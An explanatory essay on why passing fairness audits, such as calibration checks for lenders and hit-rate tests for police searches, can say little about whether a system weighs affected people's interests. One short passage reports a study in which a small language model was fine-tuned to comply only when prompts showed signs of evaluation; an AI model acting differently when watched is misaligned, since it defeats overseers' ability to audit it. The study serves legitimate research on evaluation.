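# Audits that a perfect optimizer of its deployer's objective passes automatically

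## What a passed audit shows, and when it shows nothing

An audit of an automated decision system checks whether the system has some stated property. Regulators, researchers and companies audit software that approves loans, ranks job applicants, sets prices or answers questions. Often the property concerns fairness to the people affected. For example, an auditor may check whether a lender's forecasts are as accurate for women as for men, or whether police searches find contraband equally often in every ethnic group.

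Passing many of these audits doesn't show that the organization behind the system takes any account of the people it affects. A bank that cares only about profit still wants accurate repayment forecasts for women, because inaccurate ones lose money. If it is good enough at making money, it will pass the audit without considering borrowers' interests or hiding anything from the auditor. How much a pass shows depends on which other systems would also have passed.

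### A lender and its borrowers

When a bank uses a model to decide who gets a loan, the bank is the *deployer*, the person or organization that puts a system to use and whose objective the system serves. The *affected parties* are the other people whose interests the decisions affect, here mainly the applicants. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, make much the same distinction in discussing AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people want them to pursue. They call a system directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, regardless of harm to third parties, and socially aligned if its goals include the welfare of everyone it affects. In one of their examples, a developer builds a recommendation model to maximize engagement on a social network. The model works as intended and engagement rises, but political polarization also rises steeply,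 and the developer leaves the model running.

*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) presents a model of lending that separates the bank's interests from the borrower's. Each applicant repays with probability ρ. The bank gains a fixed amount if the borrower repays and loses a fixed amount if the borrower defaults, so its expected profit u on a loan depends on ρ. The borrower's outcome, Δ, has the same form with different amounts. It is the expected change in the borrower's credit score, which rises after repayment and falls after default.

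Some invented numbers make this concrete, with the borrower's outcome in pounds for convenience. The bank makes £100 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses £400 on a default. The borrower gains £100 from a loan that works out and loses £200 from one that does not. Then

u = 100ρ − 400(1 − ρ)

Δ = 100ρ − 200(1 − ρ)

The bank breaks even at a repayment probability of 80%, the borrower at about 67%.

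The *deployer optimum* is the behaviour that maximizes the deployer's objective, giving no weight to affected parties. Here it means lending to everyone above 80% and to nobody below. Applicants between 67% and 80% do not get a loan, though on average they would be better off with one.

A bank could also take account of benefits to affected parties. Let λ, the *weight on others*, be the value a system places on a pound of benefit to them relative to a pound for the deployer. The system approves a loan whenever u + λΔ is positive. At λ = 0, this rule gives the deployer optimum. At λ = 1, the cut-off drops to 75%, and the bank knowingly makes some loans at an expected loss because the borrowers gain more from them than the bank loses.

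An optimizer that gives no weight to other people's welfare does not necessarily harm them. Liu and colleagues prove that if every loan that is profitable for the bank is also good for the borrower, pure profit maximization never lowers a group's average score. They consider this condition reasonable for ordinary credit, because a bank loses the whole sum on a default and earns only the interest on a repayment. The bank is therefore more selective about loans than the borrower has reason to be.

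The condition can fail when credit is expensive. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA, 2014), which regulates British lenders, found that people who only just got high-cost short-term loans ended up worse off in the medium term than people who just missed getting one. It later capped the price of these loans, estimating that 7% of borrowers, some 70,000 people, might lose access as a result and that a loan would probably have left them worse off. In such a market, a lender that gives some weight to others would approve fewer people than the deployer optimum, whereas the bank in the example approves more. So an auditor cannot infer λ from the approval rate either.

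### Passing because the optimum passes

An *audit criterion* is the property a system must show in order to pass. Suppose the bank's auditor asks for calibration within each group: among applicants to whom the model gives an 80% chance of repaying, about 80% should repay, whether they are men or women. The bank wants this too, because forecasts that are too low turn away good customers and forecasts that are too high lead to defaults that cost £400 each. More generally, *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt, 2018) proves that the better a model predicts, the smaller its calibration errors must be.

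A criterion is *satisfied by construction* when the deployer optimum always meets it, because meeting it is part of being optimal. In the example, the banks with λ = 0 and λ = 1 can use the same forecasts, and both pass a calibration audit. Their cut-offs differ (80% and 75%), but the audit does not examine cut-offs.

This differs from gaming a test, where a system behaves one way under examination and another way elsewhere. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, calls a system evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on a signal that correlates with being evaluated. To show that ordinary training can produce this, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when the prompt carried explicit signs of an evaluation and diverge on equivalent prompts without them.

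An auditor can try to counter gaming by disguising the test or watching the system for longer. Neither helps with the bank, because it uses the same forecasts and the same cut-off on the day of the audit as on every other day. An auditor could go through ten years of its loans without finding a lapse. (Behaviour also has limits as evidence of motive, and Santos-Grueiro proves one such limit for evaluation-aware systems.) The two banks behave differently in ways an auditor can see, but the criterion does not measure that difference.

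Moving the audit closer to real use does not help either. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) reviewed 16 benchmarks for language models and found that none scored whether a model helps its users check its answers. They argue that a model's test scores on fixed inputs cannot support claims about the finished product, whose behaviour also depends on its prompts, tools and users, and that claims about deployment need evidence from deployment. That is sound advice, but the bank's calibration record is already evidence from deployment, since it comes from real loans.

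The word "always" in the definition needs care because the deployer's optimum depends on the market and the law. A different criterion, that loans to every group should be equally profitable, shows why. When risk-neutral lenders compete, a lender that prices loans well meets this criterion, because it prices every loan to the same expected return. But Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) point out in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* that a lender might instead charge more to people who are willing to pay more. If such people are more common in one group than in another, profits will differ between the groups, and a lender at its own optimum will fail. Anyone who calls a criterion satisfied by construction therefore has to derive it first from the optimum in that particular setting.

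### How much a pass should change an auditor's mind

Let there be two hypotheses about a system. Either it serves only its deployer (λ = 0), or it also gives some weight to others (λ above 0). Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, takes a simple form here:

odds of weight on others after a pass = odds before × (pass rate with weight on others ÷ pass rate with deployer only)

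How strongly a pass counts as evidence depends only on that ratio. How hard the audit was to prepare for and how many systems failed it matter only through those two pass rates. The table starts from even odds and applies the rule to three pairs of pass rates invented for illustration.

| Pass rate, deployer only | Pass rate, weight on others | Probability of weight on others after a pass | After a failure |
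|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.97 |

While models are still crude, banks that care about applicants might pass at a rate of 0.90 and banks that care only about profit at 0.60, perhaps because only the former check their forecasts for small groups. A pass is then weak evidence that a bank cares about applicants, raising the auditor's probability from 50% to 60%.

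If a bank has a 0.99 chance of passing whether or not it is indifferent to borrowers, a pass doesn't change the probability that it is indifferent. The philosopher Deborah Mayo writes in *Insevere tests and pseudoscience* (2012) that a hypothesis sure to pass even when it is false has faced "a terrible test or no test at all". Her example is a bank "stress test" with little or no chance of failing any bank, however weak. Plenty of banks can fail the calibration audit, but they fail it by forecasting badly, which has no particular connection with indifference to borrowers.

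The pair 0.99 and 0.70 looks stranger, because a pass is then evidence against the system giving weight to others. This happens when concern for other people makes a system less likely to meet the audit's criterion. In the bank example, one group of applicants might have few other places to borrow, so that a loan that works out is worth £200 to them instead of £100. At λ = 1, the bank's cut-off for that group then falls to 67%, while it stays at 75% for everyone else. If the auditor requires the last loan the bank is willing to make in each group to be equally profitable, the bank passes at λ = 0, because that loan earns nothing in either group. At λ = 1 the bank fails, because it loses about £67 on that loan in the group with few alternatives and £25 among the rest. The auditor concludes that the bank is biased, and in a sense it is, because it gives more to the people who gain more.

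Growing capability moves audits from the top row of the table towards the other two. Let k be the chance that a deployer-only system is good enough to reach its optimum, and let r be the pass rate of systems that fall short. If the criterion is satisfied by construction, every system at the optimum passes, so the pass rate for deployer-only systems is

k + (1 − k) × r

Suppose systems that miss the optimum pass half the time (r = 0.5). If 20% of systems reach the optimum, the overall pass rate is 0.60, and if 98% do, it is 0.99. The rate approaches 1 but doesn't quite reach it, because with a finite sample of loans even a perfect forecaster will occasionally fail by chance. For systems that put weight on others, the result depends on the criterion. If their own best behaviour also meets it, as with calibration, both pass rates rise together and their ratio settles at 1. If their best behaviour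 violates it, they fail more reliably as they become more capable.

Because no pass rate can exceed 1, the ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by the deployer-only rate. If that rate is 0.99, a pass can raise a 50% probability that a system gives weight to others to at most 50.25%, even if such systems always pass. Neither making the audit easier for such systems nor rerunning it on more of the same data helps.

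If a system at the deployer optimum always passes an audit, then a failure shows that the system is not at that optimum, barring sampling noise. Suppose an auditor thinks it 80% likely that a bank has reached its optimum, and that banks that fall short pass half the time. A pass raises that probability to 89%, and a failure lowers it to almost zero. The failure doesn't show why the bank fell short. The bank may be bad at its job, someone inside it may be pursuing another aim, or it may be giving something away to its customers on purpose.

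### Three uses of an audit

People run audits to find each of those things, and a test that is good for one purpose can be useless for another. In *Insevere Tests of Severe Testing (iv)* (2022), Mayo says that data support a particular claim only to the extent that the claim has passed a test capable of exposing its errors. Two studies of real lenders, which compared the profits from different groups of borrowers, show how much a test's value depends on the claim being tested.

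These audits can detect incompetence, in the broad sense of falling short of the deployer's own objective. Coots and colleagues examined about 80,000 personal loans from an American online lending platform. Loans to White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers returned between 8.3% and 8.8% a year, while loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7%. Loans to women returned 9.1%, and loans to men returned 8.3%. By the equal-profit criterion, the platform was undercharging Black borrowers and men for their risk.

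The researchers traced the gap, at least in part, to inaccurate forecasts. The lender would not share its own risk score, so they rebuilt one from the same inputs, leaving out race and gender as American law requires. The rebuilt model underestimated how often Black borrowers would default and overestimated how often women would. A second model that included race and gender was accurate for every group, but the law forbids lenders to use it. Coots and colleagues add that such errors need not mean negligence.

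The audit worked as a test of accuracy, but it would mislead as evidence of concern for borrowers, because the failure favoured one of the groups that fair-lending law exists to protect. A lender free to use the accurate model would pass, but the researchers estimate that approvals of Black applicants would fall by 3 percentage points and their average interest rate would rise by 0.8 points.

A second use is to detect a hidden preference, meaning an aim other than the deployer's that steers the decisions. *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, 2021) studied a British lender that charged about 600% a year and had a 35% default rate on first loans. Branches assigned new applicants to loan examiners more or less at random, so the researchers could measure the lender's profit on applicants whom a lenient examiner would accept and a strict one would refuse. Among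 these applicants, immigrants brought in £570 more in long-run profit than comparable native-born applicants, nearly four times as much. Older applicants brought in £347 more than younger ones. The examiners were holding immigrants and older applicants to a higher standard than the lender's profits justified.

Dobbie and colleagues found that the examiners' pay scheme explained this better than prejudice did. The examiners' bonus grew with the number of loans they issued and shrank with defaults in the first few months. The lender made most of its money later, when customers topped up their loans over the next year or two. Immigrants and older people were more likely to default early than other applicants who were just as profitable in the long run, so examiners who wanted the bonus turned them down. When the researchers repeated the test with early default as the measure of success, the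 bias disappeared, because the examiners were serving their own objective well rather than the lender's.

Dobbie and colleagues also calculated that if the lender made its decisions using a machine-learning rule that predicts long-run profit, it would earn about 61% more per borderline applicant and the bias would disappear. That rule should pass an audit for hidden preferences, but passing wouldn't show that another loan at 600% benefits the applicant. The FCA's finding about people who only just get such loans gives some reason to doubt that it does, although the finding concerned borderline borrowers in general, not this lender's customers.

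The remaining use of an audit is to detect whether the deployer gives weight to others' interests, and this requires a criterion that the deployer optimum does not meet automatically. Liu and colleagues describe a policy in their lending model that would produce evidence of this weight. The bank accepts a limited loss of profit and, within that limit, chooses the lending rule that most raises a disadvantaged group's average credit score. At the invented bank, the auditor would look at ordinary applicants with a repayment chance between 75% and 80%. The bank refuses all of them when λ = 0 and approves them when λ = 1, at an expected cost to itself of up to £25 a loan. A bank that overestimates its applicants' chances of repaying might also approve them by accident, so the auditor would want to check whether its forecasts are calibrated.

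## Comparing how often police searches succeed

The economist Gary Becker proposed comparing a lender's profits across groups, and researchers have since applied the idea to police who search cars for drugs, comparing how often searches succeed in each group. Here the deployer is the police force and the affected parties are the motorists. A force that cares only about finding drugs passes this audit even if it searches innocent members of one group far more often than innocent members of another, while a force that limits its searches to spare innocent people can fail.

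### Becker's argument

Becker (1993), in *Nobel Lecture*, treated prejudice as a taste that people will pay to satisfy, and measured a firm's discrimination by the profit it gives up to avoid hiring or working with people it dislikes. At the time, studies of American mortgage lending compared how often banks turned down minority and white applicants with similar incomes and credit records. Becker considered this the wrong procedure and wanted researchers to look at how profitable the loans turned out to be. A bank prejudiced against Black applicants still lends to barely profitable white applicants but turns down equally profitable Black applicants. Its loans to Black borrowers should therefore earn more on average, because it has rejected the least profitable ones.

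An *outcome test* checks for discrimination by comparing how often decisions succeed in different groups. For police searches, success means finding contraband, and researchers call the test a *hit-rate test*. In *Outcome Tests of Racial Disparities in Police Practices* (Ayres, 2002), the outcomes to compare are those "about which the decisionmaker cares", so the test measures success by the officer's own goal.

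An officer who cares only about finding drugs and saving time and effort will pass the audit. Suppose a successful search is worth 1 to the officer, and every search takes time and effort worth t in the same unit. If a motorist has a probability p of carrying drugs, the officer's expected gain from a search is p − t. The officer therefore does best by searching every motorist with p above t and none with p below t. A motorist with p = t is a *marginal case*, meaning that the officer is indifferent between searching and not searching. Since t does not depend on the motorist's race, the success rate in marginal cases is t in every group.

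Suppose instead that the officer searches members of one group who have only a 20% chance of carrying drugs, while ignoring members of another group whose chance is just under 40%. Moving 100 searches from the first group to the second would turn up almost 20 more carriers for the same effort. An officer who wants only successful searches will keep shifting them this way until no gap remains. An officer who enjoys searching the first group might not, and would find fewer carriers because of that prejudice.

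In practice, an auditor usually has only average success rates, which can differ between groups even when the marginal rates are equal, as Tootell pointed out in a reply to Becker. The most influential application to policing avoids this problem by assuming that motorists respond to the police.

### The officer and the motorist

Knowles, Persico and Todd (2001), in *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, wanted a test that would work when the researcher knows much less than the officer. Officers react to many things that are never recorded. One police manual, for example, listed tinted windows, duct tape, too little luggage and attorneys' business cards as signs of drug trafficking. Their test needs only the race of each motorist searched and the result of the search.

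In the model, which Knowles and colleagues first circulated in 1999, each officer sees a motorist's race and other characteristics and decides whether to search. The officer maximizes finds, net of the search cost t. If t differs between races, they call the officer prejudiced. This is Becker's taste for discrimination in another form, since an officer who likes searching one group acts as if t were lower for that group.

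The motorist chooses whether to carry drugs. Carrying them brings a gain u if no officer searches the car and a loss j if one does, and not carrying them brings nothing either way. If the probability of a search is γ, the expected payoff from carrying is

(1 − γ)u − γj

This is positive when searches are rare and negative when they are common. It equals zero when γ = u/(u + j).

Neither side can settle on a fixed choice. If motorists of some type always carried drugs, officers would always search them, and carrying would no longer pay. If they never did, officers would leave them alone and carrying would pay again. The equilibrium lies in between, where both sides are indifferent. Motorists are indifferent when the search rate is u/(u + j), and officers are indifferent when the share of motorists carrying drugs equals t. (Nobody has to toss a coin. Within each type, the people who gain a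 little more from carrying drugs can be the ones who do it.)

So the officers' costs determine the guilt rate, and the motorists' payoffs determine the search rate. If t is the same for every race, the guilt rate is the same across races and across any other types of motorist that officers can distinguish. Marginal and average hit rates are then equal, so the auditor does not need to know what the officer saw. Search rates can still differ widely. In the invented example below, t is 0.3 and each group has 900 motorists.

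| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from carrying drugs without a search (u) | 2 | 1 |
| Loss if searched while carrying (j) | 4 | 4 |
| Search rate, u/(u + j) | 33% | 20% |
| Motorists searched | 300 | 180 |
| Searches that find drugs | 90 (30%) | 54 (30%) |
| Innocent motorists searched | 210 | 126 |

People in group A might gain more from carrying drugs because they have fewer other ways to earn money. Officers cannot see how much a motorist would gain, so they use group membership as a stand-in, which economists call statistical discrimination. Each group contains 630 innocent motorists, who have a one in three chance of being searched in group A and a one in five chance in group B. The officers pass the audit because the hit rates are equal, as the model guarantees they will be.

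### Maryland's Interstate 95

In 1993 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued the Maryland State Police for using a racial profile to decide whom to stop and search, and in the settlement the state agreed to keep the records that supplied the data. Between January 1995 and September 1996, about 80% of the motorists state police searched on Interstate 95 were Black, though only 18% of motorists on the road were Black.

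The December 1999 version of the paper covers 1,582 searches on that highway up to January 1999. Knowles and colleagues report that officers found drugs on 34% of the Black motorists they searched, 32% of the white motorists and 11% of the Hispanic motorists. The gap between Black and white motorists had a p-value of 0.33, so a gap at least this large would arise by chance about a third of the time if the true rates were equal. They concluded that the data were consistent with police who had no prejudice against Black motorists and were only trying to find drugs.

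In a 1996 memorandum, the ACLU's lawyers had used similar figures to argue the opposite. Police found contraband in 28.4% of searches of Black motorists and 28.8% of searches of white motorists, which the lawyers took to show that targeting Black motorists was unnecessary. Knowles and colleagues called this ironic, because in their model an unprejudiced force produces equal rates. The lawyers were treating the guilt rates as fixed. In the model, the rates are equal only because officers search one group more, and if officers searched that group less, more of its members would carry drugs. Both readings fit the same percentages, and neither implies that the police gave any weight to the innocent people they searched.

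Searches of Hispanic motorists clearly fail the test, because their hit rate was far below the others. By the test's logic, officers were searching Hispanic motorists on much weaker grounds than anyone else and could have found more drugs by searching other people instead. Knowles and colleagues read this as consistent with a taste for discrimination against Hispanic men. They also warned that the sample was modest (97 searches) and that Hispanic motorists who did carry drugs seemed to carry very large amounts. A special effort to spare innocent Hispanic motorists would have raised their hit rate above the others.

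### Changing the road or the definition of success

The settlement required Maryland's police to record all their vehicle searches, and only about a third of them took place on Interstate 95. Sanga (2009) repeated the test on the whole state in *Reconsidering Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*. The original result still held on the highway, but across all of Maryland in the same years, the hit rate was about 6 percentage points lower for Black motorists than for white ones, and about 25 points lower for Hispanic motorists. When Sanga extended the data to 2006, for a total of nearly 19,000 searches, the gaps grew to 10 and 30 points.

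Sanga suggests that the police may have changed their behaviour on Interstate 95, the road the lawsuit was mainly about. On other roads, between 1995 and 2006, officers found drugs in 41% of searches of white motorists and 29% of searches of Black motorists. On Interstate 95, the gap was less than 2 percentage points and could easily have been due to chance.

Part of the statewide gap may come from where officers are posted rather than from prejudice. If a force posts many officers to a high-crime area, each additional search there may take little extra effort, so officers will search on weaker grounds whatever the motorist's race. If more minority motorists drive in such areas, their overall hit rate will be lower even without prejudice. Sanga compared searches with known locations within the same neighbourhoods, which removed about 20% of the gap for Black motorists and 10% for Hispanic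 motorists. This comparison could remove too much of the gap, because commanders might have sent extra patrols to minority neighbourhoods out of prejudice.

Maryland's police, then, were not the model's perfect optimizer, and the test detected something worth investigating outside Interstate 95. The test is a reasonable way to look for prejudice or wasted effort in a real police force.

Even a perfect optimizer passes only if the auditor counts successes as the optimizer does. The main Maryland comparison counted finding any amount of marijuana, cocaine or several other drugs as a success, but officers may care much more about catching dealers. Knowles and colleagues report that if police value only large finds, the same analysis suggests bias against white drivers. The verdict on the British loan examiners also depended on how success was measured. Barnes (2005, *Duke Law Journal*) found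 that race was the strongest predictor of identifying drug traffickers, but that searched Black motorists were more likely to be innocent than searched white motorists. A force that mainly wanted to catch traffickers could therefore serve its own objective perfectly with a lower overall hit rate among Black motorists, and it would fail an audit that counted every find equally.

The model also depends on police being able to deter every motorist. Dharmapala and Ross (2003), in *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, a response with the same main title, point out that police never see most of the cars on a highway. In the invented example, officers have to search a third of group A to make its members indifferent about carrying drugs. If officers can observe only a tenth of all cars, they cannot get near that rate, and some people will carry drugs every time. Officers, prejudiced or not, will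 search these people whenever they see them. These searches always succeed, so they are no evidence of the officer's standard, but they raise the average hit rate of whichever group contains more of these people.

Dharmapala and Ross then tried different assumptions about who these undeterred motorists were. Searches of Black motorists were 9 percentage points more likely than searches of white motorists to uncover a felony amount of drugs, and 6 points less likely to uncover a lesser offence. If the undeterred are serious dealers, an auditor should drop the felony cases. The hit rate for Black men is then 5 points below that for white men, which hints at prejudice against Black men, though the result is only borderline significant. If the undeterred are people with small amounts, the auditor should drop the lesser offences. The hit rate for Black motorists is then 13 points above the white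 rate, which points to prejudice against white motorists. The original comparison, which included everyone, shows no prejudice against Black men.

They also found that searches between 6 in the morning and 4 in the afternoon succeeded about 5 percentage points less often than searches at other times. Under the original model, this gap should not exist, because officers know what time it is. I would not put much weight on the Interstate 95 result as evidence about prejudice in either direction, but the model is still useful as an illustration of what an optimizing police force would look like.

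### The innocent people whom officers search

Knowles and colleagues acknowledged the limits of their test. Their 1999 paper defines an outcome as fair if motorists who look alike in every respect except race face the same chance of a search. Statistical discrimination is unfair by this definition, because innocent drivers' chances of being searched depend on their race. They interpreted the Maryland results as showing that "efficiency, not fairness, is currently the main consideration" in the search for drugs. This is very close to saying that the police behaved like a deployer-only system.

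The legal scholar Sonja Starr goes further in *Explaining Race Gaps in Policing* (2015), arguing that the test measures, at most, whether police maximize arrests. She writes that a police department that passes "should hardly be proud of it". Maximizing arrests differs from reducing crime, because the threat of a search may deter a heavily targeted group less than it would deter the people whom police neglect as a result. It also differs from treating people equally, because an officer in the model must consider race and search the group with the higher hit rate more. American constitutional law does not excuse this merely because race predicts crime.

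Chakravarty (2023), in *Judging Justice*, gives a numerical example in which hit rates don't show how many innocent people police search in each group. There are 100 Black and 100 white motorists, half of each group carry contraband, and the police can make at most 100 searches. If they search 50 people from each group, they find contraband 50 times and search 25 innocent people in each group. If they search 60 Black and 40 white motorists, they still find contraband 50 times and the hit rate is still 50% in both groups, but they search 30 innocent Black motorists and 20 innocent white ones.

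Officers could choose the second policy purely out of dislike for one group and still pass the audit. Becker's argument relies on prejudice reducing the number of successful searches, and in this example it doesn't, because a search of either group is equally likely to succeed. The hit rate is the number of guilty people found divided by the number of people searched. To learn how heavily the searches fall on innocent people, an auditor also needs the number of innocent people in each group, which search records alone do not contain.

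### Officers who hold back

Officers may instead care about innocent people. Suppose police search one group so often that its innocent members dread driving, while everyone else finds an occasional search only a small nuisance. For simplicity, each motorist's probability of carrying drugs is fixed. A search costs 0.3, as before, so an officer who cares only about finding drugs searches anyone in either group with more than a 30% chance of carrying them. The success rate at the margin is 30% in both groups, so this officer passes.

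The caring officers add a second cost. They count each search of an innocent person in the heavily searched group as a loss of s, and they ignore the small nuisance elsewhere. Their expected gain from searching someone in the heavily searched group is

p − 0.3 − s(1 − p)

If s is one-sixth of the value of a successful search, the gain is zero at p = 0.4. These officers require a 40% chance of guilt before searching someone in the heavily searched group and a 30% chance elsewhere. They fail the audit because their marginal success rates are also 40% and 30%.

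The caring officers fail the audit because they make a real sacrifice. Suppose 100 motorists in the heavily searched group each have a 35% chance of carrying drugs. Officers interested only in finds search them all, expecting 35 finds for effort equivalent to 30, a net gain of 5. The caring officers give up that gain by letting all 100 go, which spares 65 innocent people a search.

An auditor who follows the definitions of Knowles and colleagues has to call these officers prejudiced, because they treat searches of one race as more costly than searches of another. Their reason for doing so does not matter under the definition. If the heavily searched group is Black and everyone else is white, the auditor has to conclude that the officers are prejudiced against white motorists. The bank at λ = 1 looked biased for the same reason.

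One could defend the verdict, because the officers do hold white motorists to a lower standard of suspicion. An innocent white motorist whose estimated chance of guilt is 35% might fairly object to being searched when a Black motorist with the same estimate would not be. People who care about everyone involved could disagree about whether the extra burden on the heavily searched group justifies this difference, but officers who never consider that moral question get the test's best result.

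The auditor also can't work out the motive from the hit rates. Suppose another set of officers would normally need a 40% chance of guilt to justify a search, but they enjoy searching white motorists enough to accept 30%. Their marginal success rates are also 40% and 30%. To distinguish them from the caring officers, the auditor would need other evidence, such as how much of officers' time a search actually takes.

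In the full model, where motorists respond to the police, holding back still produces hit rates of 40% and 30%, so the officers still fail the audit, but it doesn't help innocent people in the way the officers intended. When officers search the protected group less, carrying drugs becomes more attractive to its members, and more of them do it until the guilt rate reaches 40%. Officers then search at the old rate again, because that rate depends only on what motorists gain and lose. In the earlier example, an innocent member of group A would still face a one in three chance of a search. Making searches less frequent in the long run would require changing those gains and losses, for instance by giving people better ways to earn money.

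How much this matters depends on whether motorists track the odds of a search. Starr doubts that they do, citing research that potential offenders know only vaguely how likely they are to be caught and often don't adjust when the odds change. If that is right, officers who hold back on searches spare innocent people, at least for a while, but still fail the test.

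## Average and marginal success rates

In the model of police searches, average and marginal success rates are equal because motorists respond to the police. Loan applicants don't respond to lenders this way, and real motorists may not respond to the police either. Without that response, a perfect optimizer can fail an outcome test that compares averages.

*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives an example in which white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and Black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers can easily tell the low-risk drivers from the high-risk ones, and they search everyone whose chance is above 10%, whatever their race. Their searches succeed 75% of the time for white drivers and 50% of the time for Black drivers. An auditor comparing these rates would wrongly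 conclude that the officers search Black drivers on weaker evidence.

The same thing happens when risk varies smoothly. In *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2025) describe a bank that lends to anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. Among its borrowers, 71% of the blue group and 64% of the red group repay their loans. The bank applies a single standard, but the blue applicants who meet it tend to exceed it by more. Researchers call this the problem of *inframarginality* because the gap comes from borrowers who are not marginal.

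If 50% is the bank's break-even point, this bank is at the deployer optimum but fails a test of equal average success. To pass, it would have to turn away profitable red applicants or lend to unprofitable blue ones. It automatically passes a test of equal success at the margin.

An auditor cannot tell from search rates and success rates alone which group a police force treats more harshly. Simoiu and colleagues construct two police forces with identical records. Both search red drivers more often than blue drivers, and find contraband in 39% of searches of red drivers and 44% of searches of blue drivers. The first force searches red drivers above a 30% chance of guilt and blue drivers above 35%, so it is harder on red drivers. The second uses thresholds of 30% for red drivers and 25% for blue drivers, so it is harder on blue drivers. Its records look the same because it works in a place where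 guilty and innocent blue drivers are easier to tell apart. To distinguish the two forces, an auditor has to assume something that the records do not contain.

### Estimating the thresholds

Simoiu and colleagues' solution, the *threshold test*, estimates how much suspicion officers require before searching a member of a given group. For each group in each police department, the model has three unknowns: the officers' threshold, the average chance that a stopped driver has contraband, and how much that chance varies between drivers. The records provide only two rates, the search rate and the hit rate. With four groups and 100 departments, there are 1,200 unknowns and 800 observed rates.

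To close the gap, the researchers assume that the distribution of risk in each group and department combines a group component that is the same in every department with a department component that is the same for every group. This cuts the number of unknowns to 606. They also assume that the distributions are beta distributions and that each department applies a single threshold to each group.

They applied the test to 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina.

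| Driver's race | Search rate | Hit rate | Estimated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

The hit rates for white and Black drivers differ by only 3 percentage points, but the estimated threshold for white drivers is about twice as high. In Raleigh, an ordinary outcome test would have identified the wrong group as the target of bias, if the model is right. Searches there succeeded more often for Black drivers (16%) than for white drivers (13%), which suggests bias against white drivers, but the estimated threshold was lower for Black drivers (6%) than for white drivers (9%). Simoiu and colleagues suggest that more of the Black drivers had contraband in plain view. Stops of Black drivers were three times as likely to lead to a search based on an officer seeing suspected contraband,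 and such searches succeeded about half the time statewide. These easy cases would raise the average success rate without indicating the threshold officers used.

The gaps between groups persisted when the researchers simulated officers whose thresholds varied from stop to stop. Even so, Gaebler and Goel object that the threshold test is sensitive to the exact form of the model and that the data alone do not determine its estimates. (Goel worked on both papers.)

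### Requiring two comparisons to agree

Gaebler and Goel's method, the *robust outcome test*, needs only each group's decision rate and success rate. In lending, it indicates discrimination against a group if the bank approves its applicants less often than others and those it approves repay more often. In policing, it indicates discrimination if officers search a group more often than others and those searches succeed less often. If only one of the two conditions holds, the result is inconclusive.

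The test relies on a monotonicity condition. When applicants are ranked from the lowest chance of repaying to the highest, the share from a given group must either rise throughout or fall throughout. One group is then the better risk. Whatever threshold the bank applies to everyone, it will approve a larger share of that group, and those it approves will repay more often. The two comparisons therefore conflict under a single threshold and can agree only if the thresholds differ. In the example with repayment rates of 71% and 64%, the blue applicants repay more often but also get loans more often, so the auditor has no finding against the bank.

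Gaebler and Goel found that the condition held approximately in data on loans, bail, police searches and law school admissions. In simulations based on these data, decision-makers who used a single threshold almost always got an inconclusive result.

The condition can fail when one group is easier to assess than the other. In an earlier version of the paper, Gaebler and Goel (2024) give an example in which a bank with a uniform 50% threshold lends to 50% of red applicants and 38% of blue applicants. 62% of red borrowers and 67% of blue borrowers repay. Because good and bad risks are easier to tell apart in the blue group, the robust test wrongly indicates discrimination against blue applicants, so an optimizer can still fail the test.

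Gaebler and Goel then applied the test to 2.8 million stops made in 2022 by 56 Californian law enforcement agencies. The test indicated discrimination against Black people in 33 agencies and Hispanic people in 32, and nearly all the other results were inconclusive. An ordinary outcome test would have suggested that about a third of the agencies searched white people on weaker evidence than Black people, which conflicts with most other research on American policing. The researchers could not check the monotonicity condition directly, because officers in California record many details only when they carry out a search, but they found that it held approximately in similar data on pedestrian stops.

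Because the test is conservative, it would detect only severe discrimination when one group is a much better risk than the other. A bank can hold the better group to a moderately higher standard and still approve more of its members, which leaves the result inconclusive.

### Measuring marginal cases directly

Sometimes researchers can measure success at the margin. A bail judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial. Some courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so the judges see similar defendants but differ in how many they release.

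Suppose two judges each see 1,000 defendants. The stricter judge releases 600, of whom 105 miss a court date or commit another crime. The other releases 700, of whom 140 do so. The average misconduct rates are 17.5% and 20%. But the lenient judge's 100 additional releases led to 35 more cases of misconduct, so the rate among these marginal defendants is 35%. A researcher can calculate this rate separately for Black and white defendants. Arnold, Dobbie and Yang introduced this approach for bail decisions, and Dobbie and colleagues used the same idea to study the British loan examiners.

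The calculation assumes that the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge releases. If the judges disagree about who is dangerous, the 35 additional cases also reflect defendants whom one judge releases in place of others. The calculation also assumes that judges affect misconduct only through the decision to release or detain.

*What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making* (Hull, 2021) shows that marginal rates, if known, can be used to test whether a judge departs from *accurate statistical discrimination*. A judge who practises it ranks defendants by an accurate prediction of the outcome that the judge is supposed to control, may use race in making the prediction, and applies the same cut-off to everyone. Hull proves that such a judge's marginal rates are equal across races. Unequal rates therefore show that the judge is doing something else,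 such as applying different cut-offs, relying on false stereotypes or pursuing some other outcome. The marginal rates alone generally cannot show which.

If the deployer is a court that wants only to control misconduct, the definition closely matches the deployer optimum. Less capable decision-makers can also pass. In one of Hull's examples, a judge overlooks some of what a defendant's interview could reveal but predicts accurately from the rest. That judge has equal marginal rates, although a more attentive judge would make better decisions.

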